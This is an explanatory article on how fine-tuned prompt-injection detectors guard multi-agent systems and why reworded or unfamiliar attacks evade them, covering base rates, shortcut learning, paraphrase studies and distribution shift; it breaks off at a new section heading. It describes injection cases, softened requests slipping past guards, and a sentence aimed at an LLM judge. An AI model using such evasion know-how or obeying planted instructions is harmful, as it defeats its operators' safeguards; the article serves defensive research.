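# Fine-tuned classifiers as security defenders in multi-agent systems: why reworded and unfamiliar attacks get through, and how to test for it

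## What does a classifier do when it serves as the defender among several agents?

A prompt-injection detector is a text classifier that estimates whether a text contains instructions that an attacker has planted to take control of an AI system. Software teams put detectors in front of AI agents much as mail providers put spam filters in front of inboxes. Most detectors in use today are small language models that a developer has fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled examples of attacks and harmless texts. Such a detector can score above 98% on examples kept out of its training and still miss an attack that is worded differently or arrives in an unfamiliar format. These misses matter more in systems with several agents, because text that gets past the detector can travel from one agent to the next.

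### Agents and prompt injection

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a mail client or a bank's payment service, and reading what they return. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop a typical agent runs. The agent starts with a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch documents from a database and reason about a plan. It then writes a tool call, made up of the tool's name and parameters. Ordinary software executes the call, the result goes into the model's context (the text from which the model produces its next step), and the loop starts again.

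Developers usually treat the system prompt and the user's request as trusted. Tool results deserve less trust because other people write the emails and web pages that tools retrieve. But the model processes everything in a single context as one continuous text, with only separator marks between the parts, so a sentence inside an email can work as an instruction. Prompt injection is text that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the prompt, and indirect when the attacker plants it in material the model will read, such as an email. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 17 dealt with direct injection and 20 with indirect injection.

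A multi-agent system divides a task among several agents that pass messages to one another. Suppose a company uses an office assistant made of three agents. The mail agent summarises the inbox, the planning agent reads the summaries and decides what needs doing, and the payments agent can pay invoices from the company's account. The inbox holds an invoice from a caterer and an email in which a stranger has added a line asking the assistant to send money to another account. The mail agent cannot pay anyone, but its summary goes to the planning agent, which gives orders to the payments agent. If both pass on the stranger's request, the company loses money. To prevent this, the company has a detector read every summary before it reaches the planning agent.

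### From text encoder to verdict

Developers usually build a detector for this position from a pretrained text encoder, a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers. Because the encoder has been pretrained on a large body of text, those numbers already reflect the passage's wording and much of its meaning. Many released detectors start from DeBERTa, a family of encoders from Microsoft. Developers add an output layer with two classes, attack and benign, and gather labelled examples of each.

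In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) used 20,000 examples, about half of them attacks. The benign half mixed chatbot conversations with ordinary instruction-following tasks. The attacks came partly from templates that insert a foreign instruction into an ordinary task, and partly from a public competition in which people tried to hijack a model. Fine-tuning runs through the examples in batches. After each batch, the training program compares the network's output with the labels and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. Jacob and colleagues allowed three passes over the data and set aside about 1,000 examples to judge when to stop.

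The network never receives a definition of an attack, so it has to learn one from the labels in its training data. According to *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the model card for the larger of Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 detectors, a text counts as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whatever harm it might do. The first version of Prompt Guard also had a label for text that might set off unintended instruction-following, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. An email to the office assistant that politely announces new bank details for the caterer may be fraud, but it doesn't try to override any instructions, so it falls outside Meta's definition.

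The detector reads one string at a time. It doesn't remember earlier strings or see what the agent does next, which is why *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) calls such a detector stateless. Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens (words or fragments of words), so the operator has to split a long email into segments and scan each one. The detector outputs a score between 0 and 1. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the developer page for the same models, shows a score of 0.001 for a two-word greeting and 1.000 for an explicit order to ignore previous instructions. The defender sets a threshold, often 0.5 by default, and the detector flags every text that scores at or above it.

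When a classifier flags text, the operator decides what happens next. A chatbot will typically refuse the request. For agents that read email and calendars, Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, describes two other responses. The system can drop the flagged text and continue without it, or stop the task and escalate to a human. Liu counts a false alarm as a lost task in either case. For example, if the classifier wrongly flags the summary of a caterer's invoice, the caterer goes unpaid until someone notices.

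### Where it sits, and what else could do the job

A detector can read the user's request before any agent acts on it, which is the natural place to look for direct injection. It can also read tool output before an agent receives it, which in the office assistant would mean scanning the raw emails before they reach the mail agent. Or it can read the messages between agents, as in the example, where it reads the mail agent's summary, which may no longer contain the stranger's own words.

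Commercial products cover the first two places better than the third. Microsoft's Prompt Shields detector checks user input for attacks by the user, and checks both user input and tool responses for instructions hidden in documents. Microsoft's wider set of guardrails for its Foundry platform has four documented checkpoints: user input, the tool call an agent proposes, the tool's response, and the final output. None is specifically for messages between agents, so a builder who wants to check those must route them through one of the four or write a separate check. Some research systems do check these messages. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) lists one, Token-Flow Firewall, which audits text as it passes from one agent to another.

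Teams choose detectors mostly because they are easy to add. An operator can place one in the path of the text without changing the agents or their underlying models, which Jacob and colleagues call "plug-and-play". Detectors are also small and fast. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, Meta measured 92.4 milliseconds for a full 512-token text with the version of Prompt Guard 2 that has 86 million parameters in its backbone, and 19.3 milliseconds with the 22-million version. The alternative is an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to decide whether a text contains an attack, which takes much more computation. The two judges that Liu tested have 7 and 8 billion parameters, and each must process every tool output.

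Liu compared fifteen detectors released between 2023 and 2026, including PIGuard (2025) and both versions of Prompt Guard 2. Those from 2026 include Sheltron (68 million parameters), Wolf Defender and Horizon-Labs (308 million each), and Prismor (1.5 billion). Munirathinam found that the widely used open-source tools combine a classifier of this kind with hand-written rules or with a search for similar texts in a store of known attacks.

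All of these work on the text, so Wang and colleagues class them as text-level defences in a scheme that sorts 41 defence papers by where the defence intervenes. Model-level defences change the agent's own model, for instance by retraining it to ignore instructions that turn up in data, or read its internal signals while it runs. Execution-level defences restrict what the agent may do, whatever it has read. For example, the payments agent might be allowed to pay only accounts on an approved list. Unlike a detector, such a restriction still holds when nobody has recognised the attack. However, when Wang and colleagues tested eight defences from across the scheme, some execution-level ones took up to three times the computation of an undefended agent or refused so readily that complex tasks failed. The text-level ones ran efficiently but gave no robust protection against sophisticated attacks.

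### Rates, thresholds and rare attacks

The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The miss rate is the share it doesn't flag, so a detector that flags 90% of attacks has a miss rate of 10%. The false-alarm rate, also called the false-positive rate, is the share of benign texts that the detector flags. Lowering the detector's threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. At the extreme, the detector flags everything and both rates are 100%.

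The AUC (area under the curve) is a common way to evaluate a classifier without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every attack scores higher than every benign text. But the AUC covers all thresholds alike, including many that would flag far too much harmless text to be usable.

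Classifiers with similar AUCs can catch very different shares of attacks when few false alarms are allowed. Meta reports AUCs of 0.987 for its first Prompt Guard and 0.998 for the larger version of its successor on a private English-language benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to override a model's safety training. With the threshold set so that 1% of benign texts raised an alarm, the first Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of the attacks and the larger successor caught 97.5%. Jacob and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained models of different sizes on the same examples. A DeBERTa encoder had an AUC of 0.976 and caught 43.2% of attacks at 1% false alarms, while a Llama model some forty times larger had an AUC of 0.998 and caught 94.8%.

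Why insist on so few false alarms? Because almost everything a detector reads is harmless. Suppose that 1 text in 10,000 is an attack, and that the detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million texts, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 90 of them. The other 999,900 are benign, and it flags 1% of those, which makes 9,999. That gives 10,089 alerts, of which 90 are real, or about 1 in 112. In general,

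share of alerts that are real = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*),

where *p* is the share of texts that are attacks, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. With attacks this rare, *F* dominates. A perfect detection rate would improve the result only to 1 real alert in 101. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% while still catching 90% of attacks would improve it to about 1 in 12, and for half of the alerts to be real the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly 0.009%.

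Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which touched ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be as low as about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them. If the office assistant's detector reads 2,000 messages a day, the rates in that example mean about 20 false alarms a day and one genuine attack every five days, so people would probably be ignoring the alerts by the second week.

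Recent measurements show this for prompt injection. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a detector that did almost perfectly on held-out examples, then calculated how many of its alerts would be real at different attack rates. If 1 text in 10 were an attack, 89.3% of its alerts would be real, but at 1 in 1,000 only 7.0% would be. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls instead of single texts. One of them, with an AUC of 0.879, would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacked. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign records but 38.7% of harmless records that resembled attacks. A detector's false-alarm rate therefore depends on the benign text used to measure it, and an operator whose traffic looks different should expect a different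 rate.

The 1 in 10,000 above is an illustration, because nobody knows the true share of attacks in most systems and an attacker can raise it at will. The argument holds for other shares as long as attacks are rare. For this reason, Jacob and colleagues, Liu, and Meta all report detection at 1% false alarms. They set the threshold so that 1% of benign texts raise an alarm, then count the attacks that score at or above it. Jacob and colleagues, like Liu, chose the threshold using the same data on which they measured detection. This makes the detectors look slightly better than they would in use, where an operator must fix the threshold before the traffic arrives.

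Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high for a system that scans every message between its agents, because false alarms add up during a task. Jacob and colleagues also tested stricter limits. Their best detector caught 94.8% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, 65.3% at 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%.

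## Why can a rewording that keeps the meaning change the verdict?

The stranger who wants money from the office assistant can ask bluntly, politely or in passing. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) starts from the observation that attackers keep changing their wording, but their aim, to get an unauthorised task into the model's work, stays the same. A detector can't read that aim directly. It computes a score from the text, so two texts with the same aim can score differently. If the threshold lies between the two scores, the detector flags one text and passes the other. The gap between the scores depends on what the network learned during fine-tuning.

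### What fine-tuning rewards

Fine-tuning reduces an error called the loss. With the usual loss, an attack that the classifier scores at *p* adds −log *p*, and a benign text scored at *p* adds −log(1 − *p*). An attack scored at 0.5 therefore adds 0.69, and one scored at 0.99 adds 0.01. The loss depends only on the scores and labels, so any feature that separates the attacks from the benign texts in the training data lowers it. This includes shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but aren't what makes a text an attack.

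Training data for injection defences contain many surface features that let a classifier identify attacks without recognising their intent. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attack examples are mostly explicit orders to disregard earlier instructions, often placed late in the prompt and drawn from few topics. A classifier can learn these features instead of intent because they are easier to extract. It can recognise a stock phrase from a few tokens, but to recognise intent it has to work out what is being requested and of whom. The paper argues that training can favour a surface feature when that feature carries much more information about the label than intent does. This isn't quite right, since intent fully determines a correct label.

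A model can also use position in the prompt as a shortcut. Li and colleagues gave a Llama 3 model two harmless exam questions in one prompt, and it refused the second one 4.0% of the time. After fine-tuning with StruQ, a method that teaches a model to ignore instructions placed in data, it refused the second question 90.0% of the time and the first only 6.0%. This was a chat model hardened against injection rather than a separate detector, but its training data had the same bias towards attacks at the end.

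A shortcut such as keyword matching can look fairly good on ordinary data. In *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of recorded agent runs, at least one of 26 keywords appeared in 71.0% of the hijacked runs and 23.9% of the benign ones. But at least one also appeared in 97.3% of the hard benign runs, which resemble attacks. And 20.4% of the hijacked runs contained no keyword, outside recipient or outside web address, so a detector built on those three cues would have missed them.

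### A toy classifier

Suppose an office wants to pick out emails that ask to move a meeting. A simple linear classifier gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in the email, and adds a constant called the bias. It then turns the sum *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

In this example, the bias is −4, so an email with no informative words scores 0.02. Training has given "reschedule" a weight of 2.5, "calendar" 1.5 and "meeting" 2.0, and has left most other words near zero. One email reads "Please reschedule Monday's meeting to Thursday and update the calendar." The sum is −4 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 2, so the score is 0.88. A colleague words the same request differently: "Could we talk on Thursday, not Monday? Do write down the new day." This email contains none of those three words, and its other words add 0.2 in total, so the sum is −3.8 and the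 score is 0.02.

Both emails ask for the same thing, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags only the first. It would also wrongly flag a help page titled "How to reschedule a meeting in your calendar". The page asks nobody to do anything, but it contains all three words and would score about 0.88.

Training gives the other words little weight because the common telltale words soon bring the scores of easy examples close to their labels, which leaves little error for rarer words to correct. In a classifier of this kind, each training step changes the weight of every word in an example in proportion to the label minus the score, where the label is 1 for a request and 0 for anything else. When a request scores 0.5, the difference is 0.5. Once the telltale words have pushed the score to 0.88, the difference is only 0.12, so any other word in that email gets about a quarter of the adjustment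 it would have got at 0.5. At a score of 0.98, it gets a twenty-fifth.

Researchers use similar word-based features as a baseline for real detectors. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses the frequencies of up to 20,000 single words and word pairs, giving common terms less weight. The baseline gives a lower bound on how much of the attack signal a detector can recover from wording alone.

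### Why a transformer can have the same problem

DeBERTa and the other encoders behind most detectors are transformers. Each layer of a transformer recalculates the numbers for every token from the tokens around it, rather than giving each word one fixed weight. "Kill" in a question about a stuck computer program can therefore end up with quite different numbers from "kill" in a threat. Pretraining also gives words with similar meanings similar numbers. A transformer would probably classify the colleague's email correctly.

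The last step, however, works much as it does in the toy classifier. The output layer multiplies the passage's numbers by a set of weights, adds a bias and converts the result into a score. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights and the encoder beneath them until the training attacks and the benign examples score on opposite sides of the threshold. The usual loss is computed for each example separately, with no term that compares a text with its paraphrase. If a reworded attack is still classified correctly, that is because pretraining gave it a representation similar to the original's, although fine-tuning may have made the two less similar.

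Whether a text is an attack depends partly on context outside the text. A request to answer in French is ordinary when it comes from the user, but it is an injection when it comes from an email that the user wanted summarised. A detector that receives only one string, without the user's task, has to rely on how the request is phrased.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how much the verdict depends on phrasing in *False Sense of Security*. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of large language models to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, and these classifiers scored above 98% on held-out examples. A Naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, mostly scored above 95% on the same data. The similar scores alone are weak evidence that the first classifiers also relied on wording, because two methods can do equally well on easy data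 for different reasons.

The next experiment by Wang, Wei and colleagues is stronger evidence. They replaced the dangerous part of each harmful request with something innocent and kept the form of the sentence, so that a request about a bomb became one about bread. With Llama 3.1 8B and one of the datasets, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 20.6%, which means the classifier labelled about four in five of these harmless requests malicious. When they rephrased the same harmless requests in a different form, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The verdict evidently depended heavily on the form of the sentence. These classifiers use representations from a model whose weights stay fixed, while a detector's encoder changes during fine-tuning, so the figures don't transfer directly. But they show that a classifier can rely on phrasing even when it uses a capable language model's representations.

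Released injection detectors also react to single words. Li and colleagues tested five detectors on 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, first with those words and then without them. They also measured false alarms on about 4,000 ordinary harmless texts.

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary benign texts | False alarms, prompts with attack-like words | False alarms, same prompts without those words |
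|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison because their texts differ only in the words removed. Removing those words eliminated more than half of ProtectAI v2's false alarms and most of Prompt Guard 2's. Lakera Guard kept most of its false alarms, so something else about these prompts must have triggered them, perhaps their subject or format. FMOPS and Deepset flagged most of the prompts with or without those words. These figures measure false alarms, not misses. In the toy classifier, the same weights cause both errors, but a network that also uses other features can give a word too much weight and still catch attacks that lack it.

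Classifiers rely on shortcuts outside security too. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, fine-tuned small models to sort film reviews, news stories and software issue reports, with accuracies between 83% and 96%. Small edits meant to preserve the meaning changed the models' predictions, and the errors suggested that the models relied heavily on names and formatting. However, it can be hard to tell whether an edit preserves the meaning. One of their sample edits changes a film's "fresh perspective" to a "fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", which some readers would consider a different opinion.

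### How often paraphrase flips a verdict

The most direct measurements come from guard models, classifiers that screen a chatbot's prompts or replies for harmful content. They don't look for injected instructions, but developers fine-tune them on labelled examples in much the same way as classifiers that do.

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model paraphrase chatbot answers, then ran the originals and paraphrases through six open guard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In one example, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98 for safety, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", which is also a refusal but contains the word "unsafe", scored 0.41 and so counted as unsafe.

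Paraphrasing flipped verdicts from unsafe to safe, the dangerous direction for a defender, far more often than from safe to unsafe. Depending on the guard, 35.7% to 75.0% of the answers it had confidently labeled unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it labeled safe. At most 0.8% of the answers it had confidently labeled safe had a paraphrase that it labeled unsafe.

These rates probably overstate how often any single paraphrase flips the verdict, because one flip in a set of paraphrases is enough to count, so the rate rises with the number of attempts. The group of confidently unsafe answers also seems to have been small, since the rates include round figures such as 50.00% and 75.00%. In addition, a language model screened the paraphrases for changes in meaning. On a standard test with human ratings, only 64% of the sentence pairs it accepted were close in meaning, though a much stricter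 cut-off raised this to 92%. Some of the flips may therefore have been correct, because the paraphrase was milder than the original.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) controlled the meaning more tightly. It used 647 harmful requests, each in three versions that ask for the same thing and differ only in how openly they state it. Language models and human annotators checked that the intent was the same. Karne then tested four guards on all the versions, with each guard's threshold set for 1% false alarms on ordinary chat. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. Qwen3Guard went from 99% to 40%, WildGuard from 99% to 54%, and gpt-oss-safeguard from 76% to 59%, the smallest drop of the four.

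Karne also looked for the cause inside Qwen3Guard by changing the guard's internal activations while leaving the text of the indirect requests alone. The change was to add the average difference in activations between indirect and blunt versions. The guard then flagged 100% of the indirect requests that a chat model had been willing to answer, up from 26%. Adding a difference calculated only from indirect and blunt versions of harmless requests had nearly as large an effect. So the guard was responding to bluntness itself, which presumably went together with harm in its training data.

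### Released detectors with a fixed threshold

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) studied three prompt-injection detectors of the kind that would guard the office assistant: ProtectAI v2, which is built on DeBERTa, and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts. The resulting thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, far below the usual default of 0.5. Biswas then kept these thresholds fixed and tested the detectors on five kinds of material.

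The first set contained direct injections from the same collection as the harmless prompts. The next two contained indirect injections, which were instructions appended to emails or tables. Some inserted scams or misinformation, while others hijacked the answer without adding harmful content, for example by changing its language. The fourth set contained jailbreaks, and the fifth contained only harmless prompts with attack-like words. The table gives the miss rates for the first four sets, along with those of an LLM judge, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

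| Attacks | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Harmful content in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Hijacked answers in documents | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |

The three fine-tuned detectors missed from 1% to 97% of the attacks. They did best on jailbreaks, which resemble the texts their developers had in mind, and worst on hijacked answers. ProtectAI v2 also far exceeded the 1% false-alarm rate, flagging 39.7% of the harmless emails and tables and 46.0% of the harmless prompts with attack-like words.

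Resetting the threshold would not have helped with the documents. When Biswas adjusted it to give 1% false alarms on the harmless documents themselves, ProtectAI v2 missed 99.3% of the hijacking attacks and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 96.0%. ProtectAI v2's AUC on that set was 0.42, so a harmless document was slightly more likely than an attack to get the higher score. The LLM judge ranked the same texts much better, with an AUC of 0.91 and only 0.1% false alarms. Biswas concludes that the judge's threshold was simply in the wrong place. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks, but the AUC doesn't show how many the judge could catch at 1% false alarms.

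### Payload and surroundings

To find out why the detectors missed so much, Biswas separately varied whether the instruction was worded harmfully or innocently and whether it stood alone or inside a document. An innocently worded instruction inside a document is still an injection. A detector that recognised injection should score such an instruction higher inside a document than alone, because a document should not contain instructions. The average scores were as follows.

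| Detector | Innocent wording, alone | Innocent wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

Placing the instruction in a document lowered the score in every case but one, where it rose only from 0.001 to 0.005. Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to injection itself. This fits the larger Prompt Guard 2 well but ProtectAI v2 less well, because ProtectAI v2 scored the innocent wording higher than the harmful one when the instruction stood alone. An instruction that quietly asks for a different output may also fall outside the narrow definition of an attack that Meta uses for Prompt Guard 2, but the operator still has an injection that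 the detector didn't flag.

Putting an instruction inside a document also makes the text longer, and length alone might lower the score. To test this, Biswas surrounded the same instructions with equal amounts of either coherent, harmless writing or neutral padding. With 600 characters around the instruction, ProtectAI v2's average score was 0.007 in the coherent writing and 0.600 in the padding, so length wasn't the cause. The detector scored the passage as a whole, and the ordinary writing around the instruction made the passage look harmless. Prompt Guard 2's scores stayed near zero with either kind of filler.

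### Confident misses and calibration

An operator might hope that missed attacks at least get borderline scores, so that a person could review the doubtful cases. To check this, Biswas defines severity, the detector's average confidence that the attacks it missed were harmless:

*S* = (1 / |*M*|) Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ), summed over the attacks *i* in *M*,

where *M* is the set of attacks that scored below the threshold and *p*ᵢ is the score of attack *i*. If a detector misses three attacks with scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, its severity is 0.998. Across the test sets with enough misses to measure, severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 for all three detectors, however many attacks they missed. For the LLM judge it was 1.000 throughout.

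Part of this follows from how severity is defined. A missed attack scores below the threshold, so its severity must exceed 1 minus the threshold, or 0.996 for a threshold of 0.004. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the average score of the missed attacks was between 0.001 and 0.007, which is two to thirty times below the threshold. The scores weren't clustered just below the threshold, so a rule that sends uncertain cases to a person would pass most of these attacks without review.

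The standard check on a detector's confidence doesn't reveal the problem. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 20% of the texts it scores near 0.2 are attacks. Expected calibration error measures the departure from this. It sorts the texts into bins by score and averages the gaps:

error = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) · |*c*_b − *a*_b|,

where *n*_b is the number of texts in bin *b*, *N* the number of texts in all, *c*_b the average score in the bin and *a*_b the share of attacks in it. The error is called pooled when attacks and benign texts go into the calculation together. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, on documents with harmful content, the pooled error was 0.062, which looks healthy. On the attacks alone, with the same scores, it was 0.907.

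The pooled figure looks good because that test set had only 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. A useless detector that gave every text a score of 0 would put all 838 in one bin, with an average score of 0 and an attack share of 7.2%. Its pooled error would be 0.072, barely worse than the real detector's. Among *N* texts, *m* confident misses can add at most *m*/*N* to the pooled error. Prompt Guard 2 missed 13 attacks here, and those misses could add at most 0.016 to its pooled error. If only 1 text in 10,000 were an attack, the useless detector would have a pooled error of 0.0001.

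The error on attacks alone is 1 minus their average score, so the 60 attacks scored 0.093 on average. At most 18.6% of them can have scored 0.5 or higher, since a larger share would have raised the average above 0.093. At the common default threshold of 0.5, the detector would therefore have missed at least 81% of the attacks. Its miss rate was 21.7% only because its threshold was 0.004, and at that setting it also flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents.

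A classifier can be well calibrated and still miss attacks severely. If 1 in 1,000 of the texts that score 0.001 is an attack, those scores are perfectly calibrated, and each of those attacks is a miss with a severity of 0.999. Better calibration wouldn't catch them. Temperature scaling, a standard way of recalibrating scores, leaves every text on the same side of 0.5, so it can't change any verdict. Pinneri and Louizos report that it cut verdict flips among ambiguous texts from 50% to 3% for one family of guards, but only because it changed which texts counted as ambiguous.

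### Did the missed attacks work?

A missed attack matters little if the agent ignores it. Biswas ran the 210 indirect injections on two live Qwen models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, which had to summarise each document and had no other defence. The models followed the injected instruction in 41% and 43% of cases. Attacks that ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed succeeded 38–44% of the time, about as often as those they caught (37–46%). These two detectors missed 53–68% of the successful attacks, and the small Prompt Guard 2 missed at least 97%.

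The detectors let through effective attacks as well as weak ones. Larger models with other defences might well follow fewer of the attacks' instructions. All the indirect attacks also came from one collection, and each appeared at the end of a short document.

Biswas also tested the attacks with an added sentence addressed to the LLM judge, leaving the original text unchanged. The judge's miss rate rose from 70.8% to 80.9%, because a language model can follow instructions in the text it is judging. The fine-tuned detectors missed fewer attacks, because the added sentence itself looked like an attack. The miss rate fell from 55.7% to 4.3% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and from 68.1% to 18.6% for ProtectAI v2.

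### A security model and its base model

None of these comparisons shows whether fine-tuning created the weakness or merely failed to remove it. Answering that requires the same model with and without the specialised training. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compares such a pair by prompting both models to classify PowerShell scripts as malicious or benign. One is the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The other is Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model built by training Llama 3.1 8B further on cybersecurity text and then on instructions.

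On 74 matched pairs of scripts, the security model was 100% accurate and the base model 95.3%. Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts that the security model had classified correctly, changing how the commands looked but not what they did. Automatic checks, with manual review where needed, confirmed that each rewrite was valid and did the same thing as the original. The security model missed 6 of 44 rewrites in the first group, 4 of 46 in the second and 9 of 63 in the third, while the base model caught all 153.

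Fetterman also traced the verdict through the network by switching off some components and copying the activity of others from one script to another. Both models relied on largely the same components, so the security training had not built a new detector. In the traced misses, the components that normally carry evidence of malice still responded to the rewritten script, but other parts of the security model reversed the effect of that evidence on the verdict. A different prompt, which told the model to judge a script's overall purpose, fixed one group of misses but increased others, from 5 to 12 on one set of 43 rewrites. The study also proposes a test, run on unmodified scripts, that points to the commands most at risk.

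The base model's perfect record may be partly due to a general tendency to call scripts malicious. The security model's gain in accuracy came from benign scripts, and the base model leaned more strongly towards "malicious" on average. Fetterman didn't compare the two at equal false-alarm rates, so a difference in threshold could explain part of the gap.

The miss rates for code can't serve as estimates for prompts. "The same meaning" is fairly exact in code, where the rewritten script does what the original did. A reworded email may be vaguer or less urgent than the original, and the agent that reads it may act differently. Scripts also contain a limited stock of suspicious commands, so a model can easily come to rely on a few of them. In addition, both models were general text generators answering a question, not encoders with an output layer. The same trade-off could still occur with prompts: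 specialised training may raise ordinary accuracy while losing robustness that the base model had, and a developer who tests only on ordinary examples would miss that loss.

### When rewording fails or weakens the attack

Most rewordings don't fool a detector that has learned more than a few words. In Fetterman's test, the security model missed 19 scripts, all among the 26 that used six kinds of rewrite. It caught all 127 of the other scripts.

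Rewording an attack can also make the agent less likely to carry it out, because the agent has to understand and follow the new text. An instruction vague enough to look like ordinary prose may be too vague to act on. When Biswas tested reworded injections, the detectors missed more of them, but the target model also followed them less often.

Rewording doesn't always make a request less effective against the target model, though, and in Karne's experiment it made the model more likely to answer. The chat model that received the requests, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, had its own safety training and refused requests that sounded harmful. It answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one, and for 297 of these, two independent graders both judged at least one answer harmful when measured against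 the original request. The softer wording also got many of the 344 past the guards. The best guard let 153 through and the worst 321.

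## What happens when attacks arrive in a form the detector was not trained on?

A new deployment can change everything the detector reads, whereas rewording changes one text at a time. A developer may train the detector on chatbot prompts, but the office assistant may use it on calendar entries, bank records and another agent's summaries. Machine-learning researchers call this difference between training data and the data seen in use "distribution shift".

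Let *x* be a text and *y* its correct label, attack or benign. The training examples come from a joint distribution *P*_train(*x*, *y*), which gives the probability of each combination of text and label. The texts the detector receives in use come from *P*_use(*x*, *y*). A distribution shift is any difference between the two distributions. Fine-tuning reduces the average loss on examples from *P*_train, so it does little to correct the scores of texts that are rare there, even if they are common in use.

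The joint distribution of texts *x* and labels *y* equals *P*(*x*) · *P*(*y* | *x*), how often a text occurs times the probability of each label given that text. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, name the shifts after what changes. In covariate shift, the mix of texts changes but each text keeps its label. In label shift, the overall share of attacks changes. In concept drift, the same text gets a different label.

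Label shift on its own leaves the detection and false-alarm rates unchanged and alters only the share of alerts that are real. Concept drift, in which the same text's label changes, is easy to overlook. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assume that a text's label never changes, which is reasonable for prompts typed by users. The assumption fails when an operator uses a detector trained on such prompts to screen emails, where a request to answer in French, for instance, becomes an injection.

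*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for studying such shifts, treats the training and test distributions as mixtures of domains, such as hospitals or cameras. The training mixture is *P*_train = Σ *q*_d *P*_d, where *P*_d is the distribution within domain *d* and *q*_d is its share. The test mixture has different shares. A detector's overall detection rate is likewise an average of its rates in each domain, weighted by that domain's share of the attacks. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the attacks in emails and 10% of those in bank records. If 90% of the attacks in a test set are in emails and the rest are in bank records, it catches 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 10% = 86.5% of them. If real attackers put 80% of their attacks in bank records and the rest in emails, it catches only 27%, even though nothing but the shares has changed. If the test set omits a domain, the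 developer has no detection rate for it.

A shift doesn't always reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues also examined cases where it barely fell, including product review classification across categories and years, but left these out of their main collection.

### Five kinds of shift in one office

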